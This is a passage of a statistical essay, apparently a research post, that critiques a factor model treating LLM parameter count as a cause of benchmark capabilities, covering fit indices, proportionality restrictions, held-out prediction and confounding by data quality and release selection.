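The dominant factor may be neither size nor a single capability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes an old debate in psychology that suggests this possibility. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that tests can correlate positively without any general ability, because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test depends on a random 600 of them. Two tests will share about 360 skills, and if scores are sums of skills, they will correlate at about 360/600 = 0.60. A factor analysis will then find a strong general factor, even though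 no single ability produces it.

The dominant factor could easily be an index of how many separate facts and procedures an LLM has learned from its training data. A larger LLM may learn more of them, and so may an LLM of the same size with better data. The factor would then grow with size, differ between LLMs of equal size and help to predict scores on new benchmarks. It would be neither a proxy for size nor a single mechanism that a developer could switch on or improve by itself.

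### Comparing LLMs of equal size

LLMs of the same size offer the cleanest test of whether the factor is only size. A constant cannot produce correlations, so any general factor among them must come from something else. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, five LLMs with 175 to 178 billion parameters illustrate how much can vary:

| LLM | Comprehension | Language modeling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
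| InstructGPT davinci-003 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |
| InstructGPT davinci-002 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 3.11 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| J1-Jumbo | 0.53 | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| BLOOM | −0.11 | 1.06 | −0.01 |

Models of equal size clearly differ in their capabilities, but a model that is stronger in one capability is not always stronger in the others. The two InstructGPT models lead on comprehension and reasoning, while BLOOM is the best of the five models at language modeling and the worst at comprehension. Five LLMs, three from the same developer, can't establish a pattern, but they do show that size is far from determining these factors and that a factor shared by some capabilities may not extend to all of them.

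Hardy and colleagues provide similar evidence from many more LLMs. In their latent regression, merged LLMs scored 0.86 higher on the general factor than LLMs of the same size with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text). Given the slope of 1.05 per tenfold increase in size, that gap corresponds to about 6.6 times as many parameters. The gap is not evidence that merging helps, because people tend to merge LLMs that already do well, but it would not exist if the general factor were only size.

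A proper test would use LLMs of similar size, say 7 to 8 billion parameters, with only one from each independently trained base. The leaderboard is well suited to this, since the median size in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 7.24 billion. If the subtasks share only size, their correlations should be close to zero. If Kearns's residual correlations are a good guide, they should average about 0.48. Even 30 independent LLMs would be enough to distinguish between these predictions for a typical pair of subtasks, because the standard error of a correlation of 0.48 would be about 0.14.

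Researchers could address the same question in the full sample by examining the disturbances in a model that includes size. The disturbances, whose covariance matrix is Ψ, contribute ΛΨΛᵀ to the covariances among the scores. If one dimension accounts for most of this product, and nearly all the subtasks have positive weights on it, the capabilities share a general factor beyond size. Examining the whole product is better than examining Ψ alone, because rotation can move a general factor between Λ and Ψ. Adding training tokens and base LLM as upstream variables would show whether the remaining factor reflects these instead.

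If a general factor remained after accounting for model size, it could not be merely a proxy for the number of parameters. If none remained, the dominant factor could still be a real capability that size completely determined in that sample. To show that it was only a proxy, researchers would also need evidence that size raises scores by some route other than the capability.

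## Does size affect scores only through the capabilities?

Kearns and the defenders of pure measurement disagree about whether size belongs in the factor model, but both assume that size affects scores only through the capabilities. If size also affects some scores directly (the term κx), both models are misspecified. Including size does not fix this, because the direct effects can then distort γ as well as the loadings.

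Test designers face the same problem with people. A question has differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on, say, their sex or first language. *Item Response Theory* (2021) uses the term "latent regression" for a model in which an outside variable affects only the latent trait, and "MIMIC" if the variable also affects some questions directly. Kearns's model is a latent regression by that stricter definition.

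### Possible direct effects

Larger LLMs recall more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that the quality of factual recall rose in proportion to the logarithm of size across 16 LLMs with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.794. Llama models did better than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Storage capacity may explain the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that LLMs can store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter.

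Suppose a subtask requires both reasoning and knowing the names of many athletes, and the factor model has a factor for reasoning but none for recall. If two LLMs reason equally well, the larger one will probably know more names and score higher, so size has a direct effect on this subtask. If the researcher adds a recall factor, size affects the score through recall instead. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on which capabilities the factor model includes.

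Memorized test questions are a clearer case, because few people would count them as a capability. *Hubble* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into the training data of some LLMs. A single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy mostly did not improve on other questions from the same benchmarks, and it fell on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a common-sense test. Studies reviewed in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that larger LLMs memorize more text, memorize it faster and forget less of it. Larger LLMs should therefore gain more if test questions have leaked into the training data.

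Answer format is a third possible route. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) compares multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, with true-or-false versions of them. Accuracy fell from 59% to 30% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 72% to 55% for the 7-billion version, and from 84% to 69% for the 72-billion version. The gap between the smallest and largest models was 25 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 39 on the true-or-false ones, although both tested the same knowledge. But percentage points exaggerate the pattern. In log-odds, the drops are 1.19, 0.78 and 0.85, so only the smallest model's drop is clearly larger than the others.

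### Effects in proportion to the loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, proved that if size affects scores only through the capabilities, the observed scores must satisfy certain restrictions. The assumption can therefore be tested against the scores, even though nobody observes the capabilities.

Start with one factor, so that indicator i is yᵢ = λᵢf + εᵢ, and let x be any outside variable, such as log size. Assume that x tells us nothing more about the indicators once we know f. The average score of LLMs with a particular value of x is then

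E(yᵢ | x) = λᵢ E(f | x)

because the errors average zero at every value of x. Comparing two values, a and b, gives

E(yᵢ | x = a) − E(yᵢ | x = b) = λᵢ [E(f | x = a) − E(f | x = b)]

The bracket is the same for every indicator, so the differences in scores must be proportional to the loadings.

Suppose two indicators have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on a factor, and large LLMs score 0.40 higher than small ones on the first indicator. If size affects scores only through the factor, large LLMs must be 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 higher on the factor and so 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 higher on the second indicator. If they were 0.35 higher on the second indicator, the implied difference on the factor would be 0.35/0.4 = 0.875, which contradicts the 0.5. Size, or something correlated with it, must then affect at least one of the indicators other than through the factor.

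The theorem holds even if x causes nothing, which makes it useful for leaderboard data. If developers train their larger LLMs on more text, and the text improves the capability, part of the association between size and scores is due to the text, but that part must still be proportional to the loadings. A violation doesn't prove that size itself has a direct effect, because the extra text might have raised one of the scores directly.

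The factor can also rise with size along any curve, but the scores must be linear in the factor. A ceiling on raw accuracy could break the proportionality even if size had no direct effect on the scores, which is a reason to prefer Kearns's transformed scores for this test.

Passing the test would not show whether a dominant factor is a capability or only size. If the indicators had only size in common, the factor would be size itself, and its loadings would match the effects of size exactly.

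VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their theorem to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. Earlier factor analyses had supported a single factor, and researchers usually add up the answers. An earlier study had linked high scores on four of the items to a 15% to 28% lower risk of death over the next four years. The fifth item, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives again, had almost no association with mortality. In data on 12,135 people, the test gave a chi-square of 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom, which is strong evidence against the assumption that a single factor links the answers to mortality. A second test, which does not need estimates of the loadings, led to the same conclusion. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale useful, but they object to treating a good one-factor fit as evidence that the factor, rather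 than the separate items, matters for other outcomes.

### Nineteen slopes and five capabilities

With several factors, the slopes of the indicators on size no longer have to be proportional to one column of loadings. They must instead be a weighted sum of all the columns:

slopes = Λγ

Suppose size affects scores only through factors A and B. One subtask loads on A at 0.8, another loads on B at 0.6, and a third loads on A at 0.4 and on B at 0.3. If the first two subtasks have slopes of 0.40 and 0.30 on size, each factor must have a slope of 0.5, so the third subtask's slope must be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. Three subtasks and two factors therefore give one testable restriction. Kearns has 19 subtasks and five factors, which gives 14. Rotating the factors does not affect these restrictions, because it changes the loadings Λ and the factor slopes γ but not the subtask slopes they can jointly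 produce.

Kearns did not present his results as a test of these restrictions, but his published fit statistics are enough to calculate one. The degrees of freedom below come from putting his chi-square and RMSEA values into the RMSEA formula, with 4,395 LLMs:

| Transformed scores | Chi-square | RMSEA | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 1,547 | 0.0623 | 86 |
| With size | 2,127 | 0.0679 | 100 |

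A direct count gives the same numbers. Nineteen subtasks have 190 variances and covariances, and the model without size has 104 free parameters, which leaves 86 degrees of freedom. Including size adds 19 covariances but only five coefficients, which raises the degrees of freedom to 100.

The two chi-squares can be compared even though only one of the models contains size. If size were added to the first model and allowed to covary freely with each subtask, the model would reproduce all 19 new covariances exactly, so its chi-square would still be 1,547 on 86 degrees of freedom. The structured capabilities model is a restricted version of this expanded model, and its 14 restrictions raise chi-square by 580.

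If the restrictions were true, the expected increase would be about 14, and an increase of more than 36 would occur less than once in a thousand samples. The data therefore reject the assumption that size is related to the 19 subtasks only through these five factors. With the raw accuracies, adding size also increases the chi-square by roughly 630, from about 2,990 (calculated from the RMSEA of 0.0876) to 3,615. The rejection does not depend on the transformation or on how Kearns handled scores at or below chance.

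### How serious the violation is

One reason for caution is that chi-square grows with sample size. *Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* notes that tests of the difference between two chi-squares share this weakness. One remedy, described in *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*, is to calculate an RMSEA for the added restrictions alone:

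√[(580 − 14) / (14 × 4,394)] = 0.096

0.096 is well above the 0.062 for the model without size, so the restrictions on size fit worse than the rest of the model. By Kearns's conventions, 0.096 is just inside the acceptable range, though he applied those conventions to whole models.

The violation looks smaller by SRMR, the average gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, which rises only from 0.0110 to 0.0135 when size is added. If all the extra misfit is in the 19 correlations between size and the subtasks, the model is typically off by about 0.03 on each. Those correlations run from about 0.35 to 0.72, judging by how much variance size explained in each subtask. SRMR and RMSEA can disagree here because the subtasks correlate strongly and contain fairly little error, so even small gaps raise chi-square and RMSEA a lot.

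Many of the LLMs are modified copies of one another, but the increase of 580 would still be significant at the 5% level unless the sample were equivalent to fewer than about 180 independent LLMs.

A more serious problem is that the model without size already fits badly by the chi-square test (1,547 on 86 degrees of freedom). The calculation for the 14 restrictions assumes that this less restricted model is correct. If there are really six capabilities, size may affect some subtasks through the missing one, and then the slopes for size will not fit the five columns of loadings. Kearns's parallel analysis narrowly supported a sixth factor after he removed the effect of size. Some of the 580 could come from a missing capability, but the subtasks responsible can't be identified from the published statistics.

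Size could also have large direct effects that the test cannot detect. If size directly raised every subtask's score in proportion to that subtask's loading on one of the factors, the fit would be perfect and γ would include the whole effect. The small gap of 0.03 therefore shows that five factors can reproduce most of the association between size and the subtasks, but not that most of the association passes through the capabilities.

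### Size and the separate benchmarks

The latent regression by Hardy and colleagues covers six benchmarks rather than the subtasks of a single benchmark. If size affected scores only through the general factor of their bifactor structure, all six benchmark-specific slopes would be zero.

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
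| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Five of the six direct effects of size on benchmark scores are close to zero, which is some evidence for a single general factor. The exception is MMLU-Pro, where larger LLMs score higher than smaller ones at the same level of the general factor, so that factor alone does not explain the whole effect of size. Cai and colleagues also found an uneven effect, with size more closely linked to common sense than to instruction following.

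The MMLU-Pro slope depends heavily on which questions are used. Its reliability of 0.57 implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 across random selections of questions, so some selections would give a slope near zero and others a slope near 1. The slopes for the other benchmarks are too small and unstable to interpret. For example, Hardy and colleagues describe the MuSR slope as negative, but their table gives +0.04.

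Factual recall is the most likely explanation for the MMLU-Pro result, since MMLU-Pro is the most knowledge-heavy of the six benchmarks and recall rises regularly with size. But the MMLU-Pro factor includes anything its questions share beyond the general factor, such as their format or their presence in training data. The IFEval results give some reason to doubt that larger LLMs are generally better at following instructions about format. The IFEval-specific factor hardly changed with size, but it was 1.82 higher for LLMs with a chat template, which suggests that developers had tuned those LLMs to follow instructions.

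The slope of −0.05 for BIG-Bench Hard is consistent with the rejection of Kearns's 14 restrictions, because a single factor for the whole benchmark can't show whether size helps more than expected on some subtasks and less on others.

### Adding factors or direct paths

A defender of either view could respond by adding factors. A sixth factor would reduce the restrictions on the size slopes from 14 to 13, and a seventh to 12. Adding a factor is reasonable if it represents something like factual recall, which researchers could measure with other tests. Hardy and colleagues' MMLU-Pro factor does much the same for a whole benchmark.

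Adding factors makes the assumption harder to test, because with enough of them any set of slopes will fit. At the extreme, a researcher could add a factor equal to log size, with the direct effects κ as its loadings. Size would then affect scores only through the "capabilities", but one of those capabilities would be log size itself.

Alternatively, the researcher can keep the five factors and let size affect a few subtasks directly. Each direct effect uses up one of the 14 restrictions, and the researcher has to choose which subtasks have direct effects. Scores and sizes alone are not enough to make that choice, as *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows for a single factor. If every indicator may have a direct effect, adding a constant c to the effect of size on the factor and subtracting λᵢc from each direct effect leaves the fit unchanged.

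The earlier pair of indicators had loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 and size effects of 0.40 and 0.35. Two explanations fit them equally well:

| Explanation | Effect of size on the factor | Direct effect on indicator 1 | Direct effect on indicator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 has no direct effect | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Indicator 2 has no direct effect | 0.875 | −0.30 | 0 |

The first explanation says that large LLMs have an unfair advantage on indicator 2, while the second says that they have a disadvantage on indicator 1 and that size improves the capability much more than the first implies. To choose between them, a researcher needs an anchor, which is an indicator that size is known not to affect directly. With five factors, the model needs at least five anchors, and their loadings must differ enough to determine all five coefficients in γ. *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and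 Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (2024) gives conditions under which such effects can be estimated with several factors and right-or-wrong answers, but researchers still have to judge whether those conditions suit their test.

Choosing the paths that most improve the fit is risky because some will only match chance features of the sample. Choosing them from the content of the subtasks, before looking at the fit, would be more convincing. Ruin names covers comic alterations of the names of films and musicians, and Sports understanding tests whether an LLM can judge if statements about real athletes are plausible. Both depend on factual recall, so size should have a positive direct effect on them if the model has no recall factor. Boolean expressions requires no world knowledge and would be a natural anchor. If the predicted paths accounted for much of the 580, and did so again in a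 new set of LLMs, that would be good evidence that recall is one of the routes from size to scores that the five factors miss.

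## Does adding size improve fit and prediction?

A factor model can do better than its rivals even if it is misspecified. Kearns reports that his model has lower AIC and BIC than a factor model without size, and that it predicts scores on held-out subtasks with less error than principal components do.

### The fit indices

These are the results for the transformed scores:

| Index (better direction) | Without size | With size |
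|---|---|---|
| AIC (lower) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| CFI (higher) | 0.9836 | 0.9782 |
| RMSEA (lower) | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |
| SRMR (lower) | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |

AIC and BIC clearly favor the model with size, while the absolute indices (CFI, RMSEA and SRMR) slightly favor the one without it. The same is true for raw accuracies. Kearns uses the absolute indices to argue for the transformation but uses AIC and BIC to argue for including size.

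The absolute indices measure how well a model reproduces the covariances among its own variables, and the model with size has 19 more covariances to reproduce. AIC and BIC depend on which variables the software includes when it calculates the likelihood.

Kearns used lavaan, which by default treats an observed cause such as log size as fixed. According to the lavaan manual, the software then sets the variable's mean and variance to their sample values instead of estimating them. The log-likelihood has also left out fixed variables since 2018, according to the release notes for the 0.6 series. Under this default, Kearns's AIC is based on the probability of the scores *given size* in one model and the probability of the scores alone in the other.

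Kearns does not mention the setting, but his results show that he kept the default. The gaps between BIC and AIC imply 104 parameters without size and 109 with it, and the five extra are the coefficients in γ. Treating size as random would have added at least a sixth, its variance, which lavaan does not estimate for a fixed variable, as its developer Yves explained in *conditional.x = TRUE* (2016). AIC would also have risen, because a normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1 adds about 2.84 to it per LLM, or roughly 12,500 in total, far more than the reported drop.

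This default can mislead people who compare models. Answering a question from Torenvliet (2025) in *Blavaan testing moderation / mediation / independent effects differences*, Ed Merkle compared two models of the same three variables. Both fitted perfectly, with a chi-square of zero, but their likelihoods differed greatly because one model treated two variables as fixed and the other only one. With no fixed variables, the likelihoods were equal. Merkle added that the default is useful for comparing how well models predict the variables that are not fixed. Kearns's comparison is legitimate for that purpose because both of his models predict the same 19 scores.

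### How well size and scores predict each other

AIC fell by 3,295 even though the five extra parameters added 10 to it, so twice the log-likelihood rose by 3,305. The rules of conditional probability give that gain a simple meaning:

p(scores | size) / p(scores) = p(size | scores) / p(size)

Knowing an LLM's size improves the prediction of its scores by the same factor as knowing its scores improves the prediction of its size. If the variables are normally distributed and there are N LLMs, the gain in twice the log-likelihood is about −N ln(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in log size that the scores explain. Solving for R² gives

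R² = 1 − exp(−3,305 / 4,395) = 0.53

By this measure, the 19 scores account for about half of the variance in log size under the structured capabilities model. The association is clear even though many of the LLMs are modified copies of one another. With the same R², including size would improve both AIC and BIC even in a sample of only 30 independent LLMs.

But the factor model without size is the structured capabilities model with γ set to zero, so a lower AIC for the model with size shows only that γ is not zero, meaning that size is related to the capabilities. Neither side denies this. Defenders of pure measurement can accept it because their model allows the capabilities to depend on anything, including size.

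Almost any variable related to the scores would pass the same test. With 4,395 LLMs and five extra coefficients, AIC falls if the R² exceeds 0.23%, and BIC falls if it exceeds about 1%. An LLM's download count would probably pass, although downloads are more likely to be an effect of good scores than a cause. An LLM's average score on the other five leaderboard benchmarks might lower AIC even more than size does, but that wouldn't show that doing well on MMLU-Pro causes an LLM to do well on BIG-Bench Hard.

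AIC and BIC do not favor Kearns's way of including size either. His model allows size to affect the subtasks only through the five capabilities, a restriction that raises chi-square by 580. A model that let size relate freely to each of the 19 subtasks would have 14 more parameters, but its AIC (about 218,191) and BIC (about 218,976) would both be lower than Kearns's. In that model, the scores would explain 59% of the variance in log size instead of 53%.

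### The held-out subtasks

The prediction experiment is harder to pass, because the predictors have to work on a subtask that played no part in estimating the capabilities. For each held-out subtask, Kearns fitted linear regressions of its transformed scores on five capabilities, on five principal components and on log size alone, using the bottom 80% of LLMs on that subtask to predict the top 20%. The mean squared errors, averaged over the 19 subtasks, were:

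| Predictors | Bottom 80% (training) | Top 20% (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Log size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Size alone did worse than both alternatives on every subtask. An LLM's scores on related subtasks predict its score on a new one much better than its parameter count does.

The difference between the structured capabilities and the principal components is much less certain. The structured capabilities had the lower test error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 for the difference in average test error and acknowledges that the difference is not significant. His t-test seems to treat the two sets of errors as independent samples, although they come from the same subtasks. A paired test on his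 published figures gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

Most of the average advantage comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere, given the rest of their day:

| Held-out subtask | Structured capabilities | Principal components | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 4.208 |
| Navigate | 0.504 | 1.260 | 0.756 |
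| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 0.665 |
| Ruin names | 0.351 | 0.974 | 0.623 |
| Other 15, total | 10.394 | 10.172 | −0.222 |
| All 19, total | 21.963 | 27.993 | 6.030 |

The temporal sequences subtask accounts for 4.208 of the total difference of 6.030, or 70%. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. On the 15 subtasks grouped in the table, the principal components did slightly better overall.

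The temporal sequences subtask may have such large errors because the transformation stretches the top of the scale. It has 250 questions with four options each. If α is 1, going from 240 to 249 right answers changes the transformed score about 11 times as much as going from 125 to 134. A few LLMs with nearly perfect scores can therefore account for most of the mean squared error. The transformed score is undefined for perfect scores, so the error also depends on how Kearns handled those.

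If the errors are compared as ratios, so that every subtask has equal weight, the structured capabilities had about 10% less test error than the principal components, compared with 22% less on Kearns's averages. Their training error was also lower on 15 of the 19 subtasks, although the average gap was only 5%. A small real advantage is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish a large one.

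### A split that penalizes weak predictors

Splitting the LLMs by their scores on the held-out subtask also makes size alone look worse than it is. Suppose the transformed scores are standardized and normally distributed, so that the top 20% of LLMs average 1.40. Some of them are in that group partly because of luck or a skill specific to that subtask, neither of which can be predicted from other information. Even with the correct regression line for the whole sample, a predictor that explains 30% of the variance will give this group an average prediction of 0.30 × 1.40 = 0.42, which is 0.98 too low. One that explains 80% will give an average of 1.12, which is 0.28 too low.

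Fitting the line only to the bottom 80% worsens the problem, because cutting off the highest scores tends to flatten the slope. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by splitting their LLMs by training compute, which does not depend on the scores they were trying to predict. The problem matters less when comparing structured capabilities with principal components, since the two predict about equally well.

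### Why the test does not isolate size

Even a large and reliable advantage would not have shown that including size was responsible, because the structured capabilities model also differs from principal components in having error terms and using transformed scores. Kearns followed Ruan and colleagues in computing the principal components from raw accuracies, but then used them to predict transformed scores. This could make their predictions worse for the best LLMs, where a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large gain in the transformed score.

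Kearns expected principal components to do worse partly because, without error terms, they would overfit the subtasks they came from. His other reason was that the leading component, which explained at least 73% of the variance in every run, is a proxy for size. The second reason cannot explain the difference in prediction error, because the regression uses all five components, and rotating them to spread size across all five would not change its predictions.

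Kearns fitted two factor models of the transformed scores to the full set of subtasks, one with size and one without, but tested only the one with size in the prediction experiment. Testing the other with the same five factors, held-out subtasks and split would isolate what size adds to prediction. It would also be useful to test principal components of the transformed scores, because comparing them with the factor model without size would show what the error terms add.

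It would also be better to hold out whole groups of LLMs derived from the same base. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) kept only one version of each LLM in their table for a similar reason. They point out that near-duplicates make the prediction task too easy, because one version's scores can almost be read off from another's.

### When knowing the size helps

There is good reason to expect size to add little in Kearns's experiment, because each LLM's scores on 18 other subtasks already leave little uncertainty for size to reduce.

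Suppose a capability has a variance of 1 and each available score loads on it at 0.8, with an error variance of 0.36. If γ is 0.6, knowing the size reduces the variance of the capability from 1 to 0.64 before any scores are available. With k scores, the remaining variance is

1 / (1/v + k × 0.64/0.36)

where v is 1 without size and 0.64 with it.

| Scores available | Remaining variance without size | Remaining variance with size | Reduction due to size |
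|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 5% |
| 18 | 0.0303 | 0.0298 | 2% |

Kearns's experiment corresponds roughly to the last row. Size could help somewhat more in his model, because it has five capabilities and some of them depend mainly on a few subtasks. Still, an experiment that varied the number of available scores would better test what size contributes.

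Including size is most useful in the first row, where nobody has evaluated the LLM yet. A factor model without upstream variables can only predict that the LLM will be average. A factor model that includes size can do better, and Cai and colleagues also add training tokens and model family, which lets them put a prediction interval around the expected score. This helps a developer decide whether to train a larger LLM, which has no scores yet.

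Size can also help when an LLM has only one or two scores, perhaps because the other benchmarks are expensive to run. With more scores, the scores soon provide most of the information needed for prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 recent LLMs on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. They fitted a two-factor model to the scores on a logit scale, without using size. When they hid some of the known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. They also predicted scores for 27 newly released LLMs, using data that predated each release. With five scores from the new LLM, the median error was 4.83 points.

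Half of the predictions missed by more than those medians, and the public scores come from developers and testers who did not all use the same settings. But the method works for LLMs whose developers do not publish their sizes, and the errors are small enough that adding size to five well-chosen scores could improve the predictions only a little.

A factor model can use size for prediction without treating it as a cause. A researcher could treat log size as a twentieth indicator that loads on the five capabilities. Size would then depend on the capabilities, the reverse of Kearns's model, but the two models imply exactly the same covariances and would make the same predictions.

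## What a factor model needs before it supports causal claims

In explaining why he added model size, Kearns calls it an "exogenous upstream cause" of capabilities, but he says in a footnote to that phrase that the structured capabilities model does not allow causal inference. He repeats this in his limitations, noting that his data are purely observational and that he can write of capabilities "causing" scores only in scare quotes. The disclaimer therefore covers both sets of arrows in his model, from size to capabilities and from capabilities to scores.

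The disclaimer is correct, but one of his conclusions goes beyond it. Calling a general factor an illusory proxy for scale implies that size, rather than a shared capability, causes scores to rise together. The descriptive claim that the factor correlates with log size is not in dispute. To defend the causal claim, or to tell a developer what a larger LLM could do, a researcher needs several things that no fit index can provide.

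### The direction of the arrow

Let x be standardized log size. In Kearns's model, f = γx + ζ, the covariances between size and the capabilities are γ, and those between size and the scores are Λγ. If we replace the arrow from size to the capabilities with plain covariances φ, the covariances between size and the scores become Λφ, so setting φ = γ leaves them unchanged. The covariances among the scores can also stay the same, as they do when a researcher omits size. Both models use one parameter per capability to link it to size, so they have the same degrees of freedom, the same chi-square and, if the software counts the same variables in both likelihoods, the same AIC and BIC. Reversing the arrow, as in the model that treats log size as a twentieth indicator, also leaves the fit unchanged.

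For example, if the loadings are 0.8 and 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the two scores have covariances of 0.48 and 0.30 with size and 0.40 with each other. These covariances are the same whether size raises the capability, the capability raises size, or the two are only correlated.

The case for the arrow from model size comes from knowing how developers build LLMs. They choose the number of parameters before training, and nobody can test an LLM until it exists, so its scores cannot have caused its size. The order is slightly less clear for a pruned LLM like Minitron 4B, but its size still came before its scores.

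A model's size is set before its capability is measured, but the two could still have a common cause. A company with a large budget can afford more parameters, better engineers and cleaner data. Size would then correlate with capability even if adding parameters did not improve performance.

### Three meanings of "the effect of size"

A researcher has to say what would change along with size and what would stay fixed before asking whether an estimate of the effect of size is right. The scaling law L = E + A/s^α + B/t^β shows how much this matters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters multiplies the size term A/s^α by 0.79. Doubling the tokens multiplies the data term B/t^β by 0.82, and halving the tokens multiplies it by 1.21.

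Training compute is roughly 6st, so a developer who doubles the size without using more compute has to halve the tokens. The table gives the change in loss for two LLMs, one with the size and data of Llama 2 7B and one with those of GPT-3. A negative number is an improvement.

| LLM | Size doubled, same tokens | Size doubled, same compute | Size and tokens both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −0.038 | −0.007 | −0.064 |
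| 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | −0.013 | +0.041 | −0.057 |

Doubling the larger LLM's size lowers its loss if the number of training tokens stays fixed, but raises it if compute stays fixed. The model already has many parameters for its data, so its size term is only 0.06, while its data term is 0.25. Extra parameters can only reduce the size term, and keeping compute fixed means halving the data, which increases the larger data term. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula in 2024 and got rather different coefficients, but the effects have the same signs. With their coefficients, doubling the size at fixed compute changes the loss by −0.020 for the smaller LLM and +0.025 for the larger.

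The same ambiguity applies to any capability that improves as loss falls. Kearns's γ does not correspond to any one column because it depends on how the number of training tokens varied with model size among the LLMs on the leaderboard. His data do not include token counts.

Even with tokens and compute settled, there are many ways to double an LLM's parameter count. A developer can add layers, widen the existing ones or add experts that are mostly inactive. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls this problem "multiple versions of treatment". His lecture slides, *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, give a way to interpret estimates for such treatments. If we apply it to size and assume no confounding, the difference between 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLMs is the difference we would expect in a trial that randomly assigned each LLM a size, then a design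 drawn at random from those in use at that size. That is a legitimate causal quantity, but it would change whenever the popular designs changed, and a developer could not use it to choose a design.

### When larger LLMs also get better data

"Exogenous" has a precise meaning here, namely that size is uncorrelated with the disturbance ζ. Suppose that a capability depends on log size x and on the quality of the training data q, both standardized:

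f = 0.4x + 0.5q + other causes

If companies that pay for large LLMs also pay for clean data, so that data quality q and log size x correlate at 0.5, a researcher who has no measure of q will estimate a slope of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. When log size has a standard deviation of 1, doubling the parameters adds 0.69 to x. The fitted slope predicts that capability will rise by 0.45 standard deviations, but a developer who doubles the size and keeps the same data will gain only 0.28.

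The mistake would not show up in the model's fit. The model would even pass VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, because the part of the slope that comes from data quality is also proportional to the loadings.

Confounding by data quality could explain the whole slope of 0.65 only if data quality had an effect of about 0.8 and a correlation with size of about 0.8, which are high values for a single variable. Values of 0.57 for each would explain half the slope. The effect of size is therefore probably positive, at least when training data isn't cut to compensate for the extra parameters, but it could be much smaller than 0.65.

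Confounding can also hide part of the effect, as contributor and deployment seem to have done on the Open LLM Leaderboard. If the small LLMs in a sample are newer and have better data, q and x might correlate at −0.3, and the slope would fall to 0.25.

Controlling for everything that correlates with size also causes problems, because it can remove part of the effect of size. Some developers choose the number of parameters first and then set the number of tokens in proportion, so the effect of their decision to build a larger LLM includes the effect of the extra data. A researcher who controls for tokens estimates the effect of size with tokens held fixed, while one who leaves them out estimates, at best, the effect of increasing both.

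### LLMs that nobody releases

Kearns doubts that LLMs form a population in the usual statistical sense, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Such selection can badly distort the estimated slope on model size in either direction.

Suppose that capability rises by 0.6 for each standard deviation of log size, that the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.8, and that developers release an LLM only if its capability is above zero, the average for all the LLMs they train. Among small LLMs, one standard deviation below the average log size, only 23% are released. These are unusually good for their size, and their average capability is 0.46. Among large LLMs, one standard deviation above the average, 77% are released, with an average capability of 0.91. The apparent slope is therefore (0.91 − 0.46)/2 = 0.22, little more than a third of the true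 one. Selection has made size and the disturbance negatively correlated among released LLMs, although they were unrelated among all the LLMs that developers trained.

A different release rule would have the opposite effect. Large LLMs are expensive to run, so developers have little reason to release one that barely beats their small ones. If developers released every small LLM but only the better half of the large ones, the averages would be −0.60 and 1.24, and the apparent slope would be 0.92.

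The leaderboard that Kearns used makes the results of every submitted LLM public and permanent. This stops people from withdrawing bad results, but not from testing privately and submitting only their best attempts.

### Whether capabilities can cause scores

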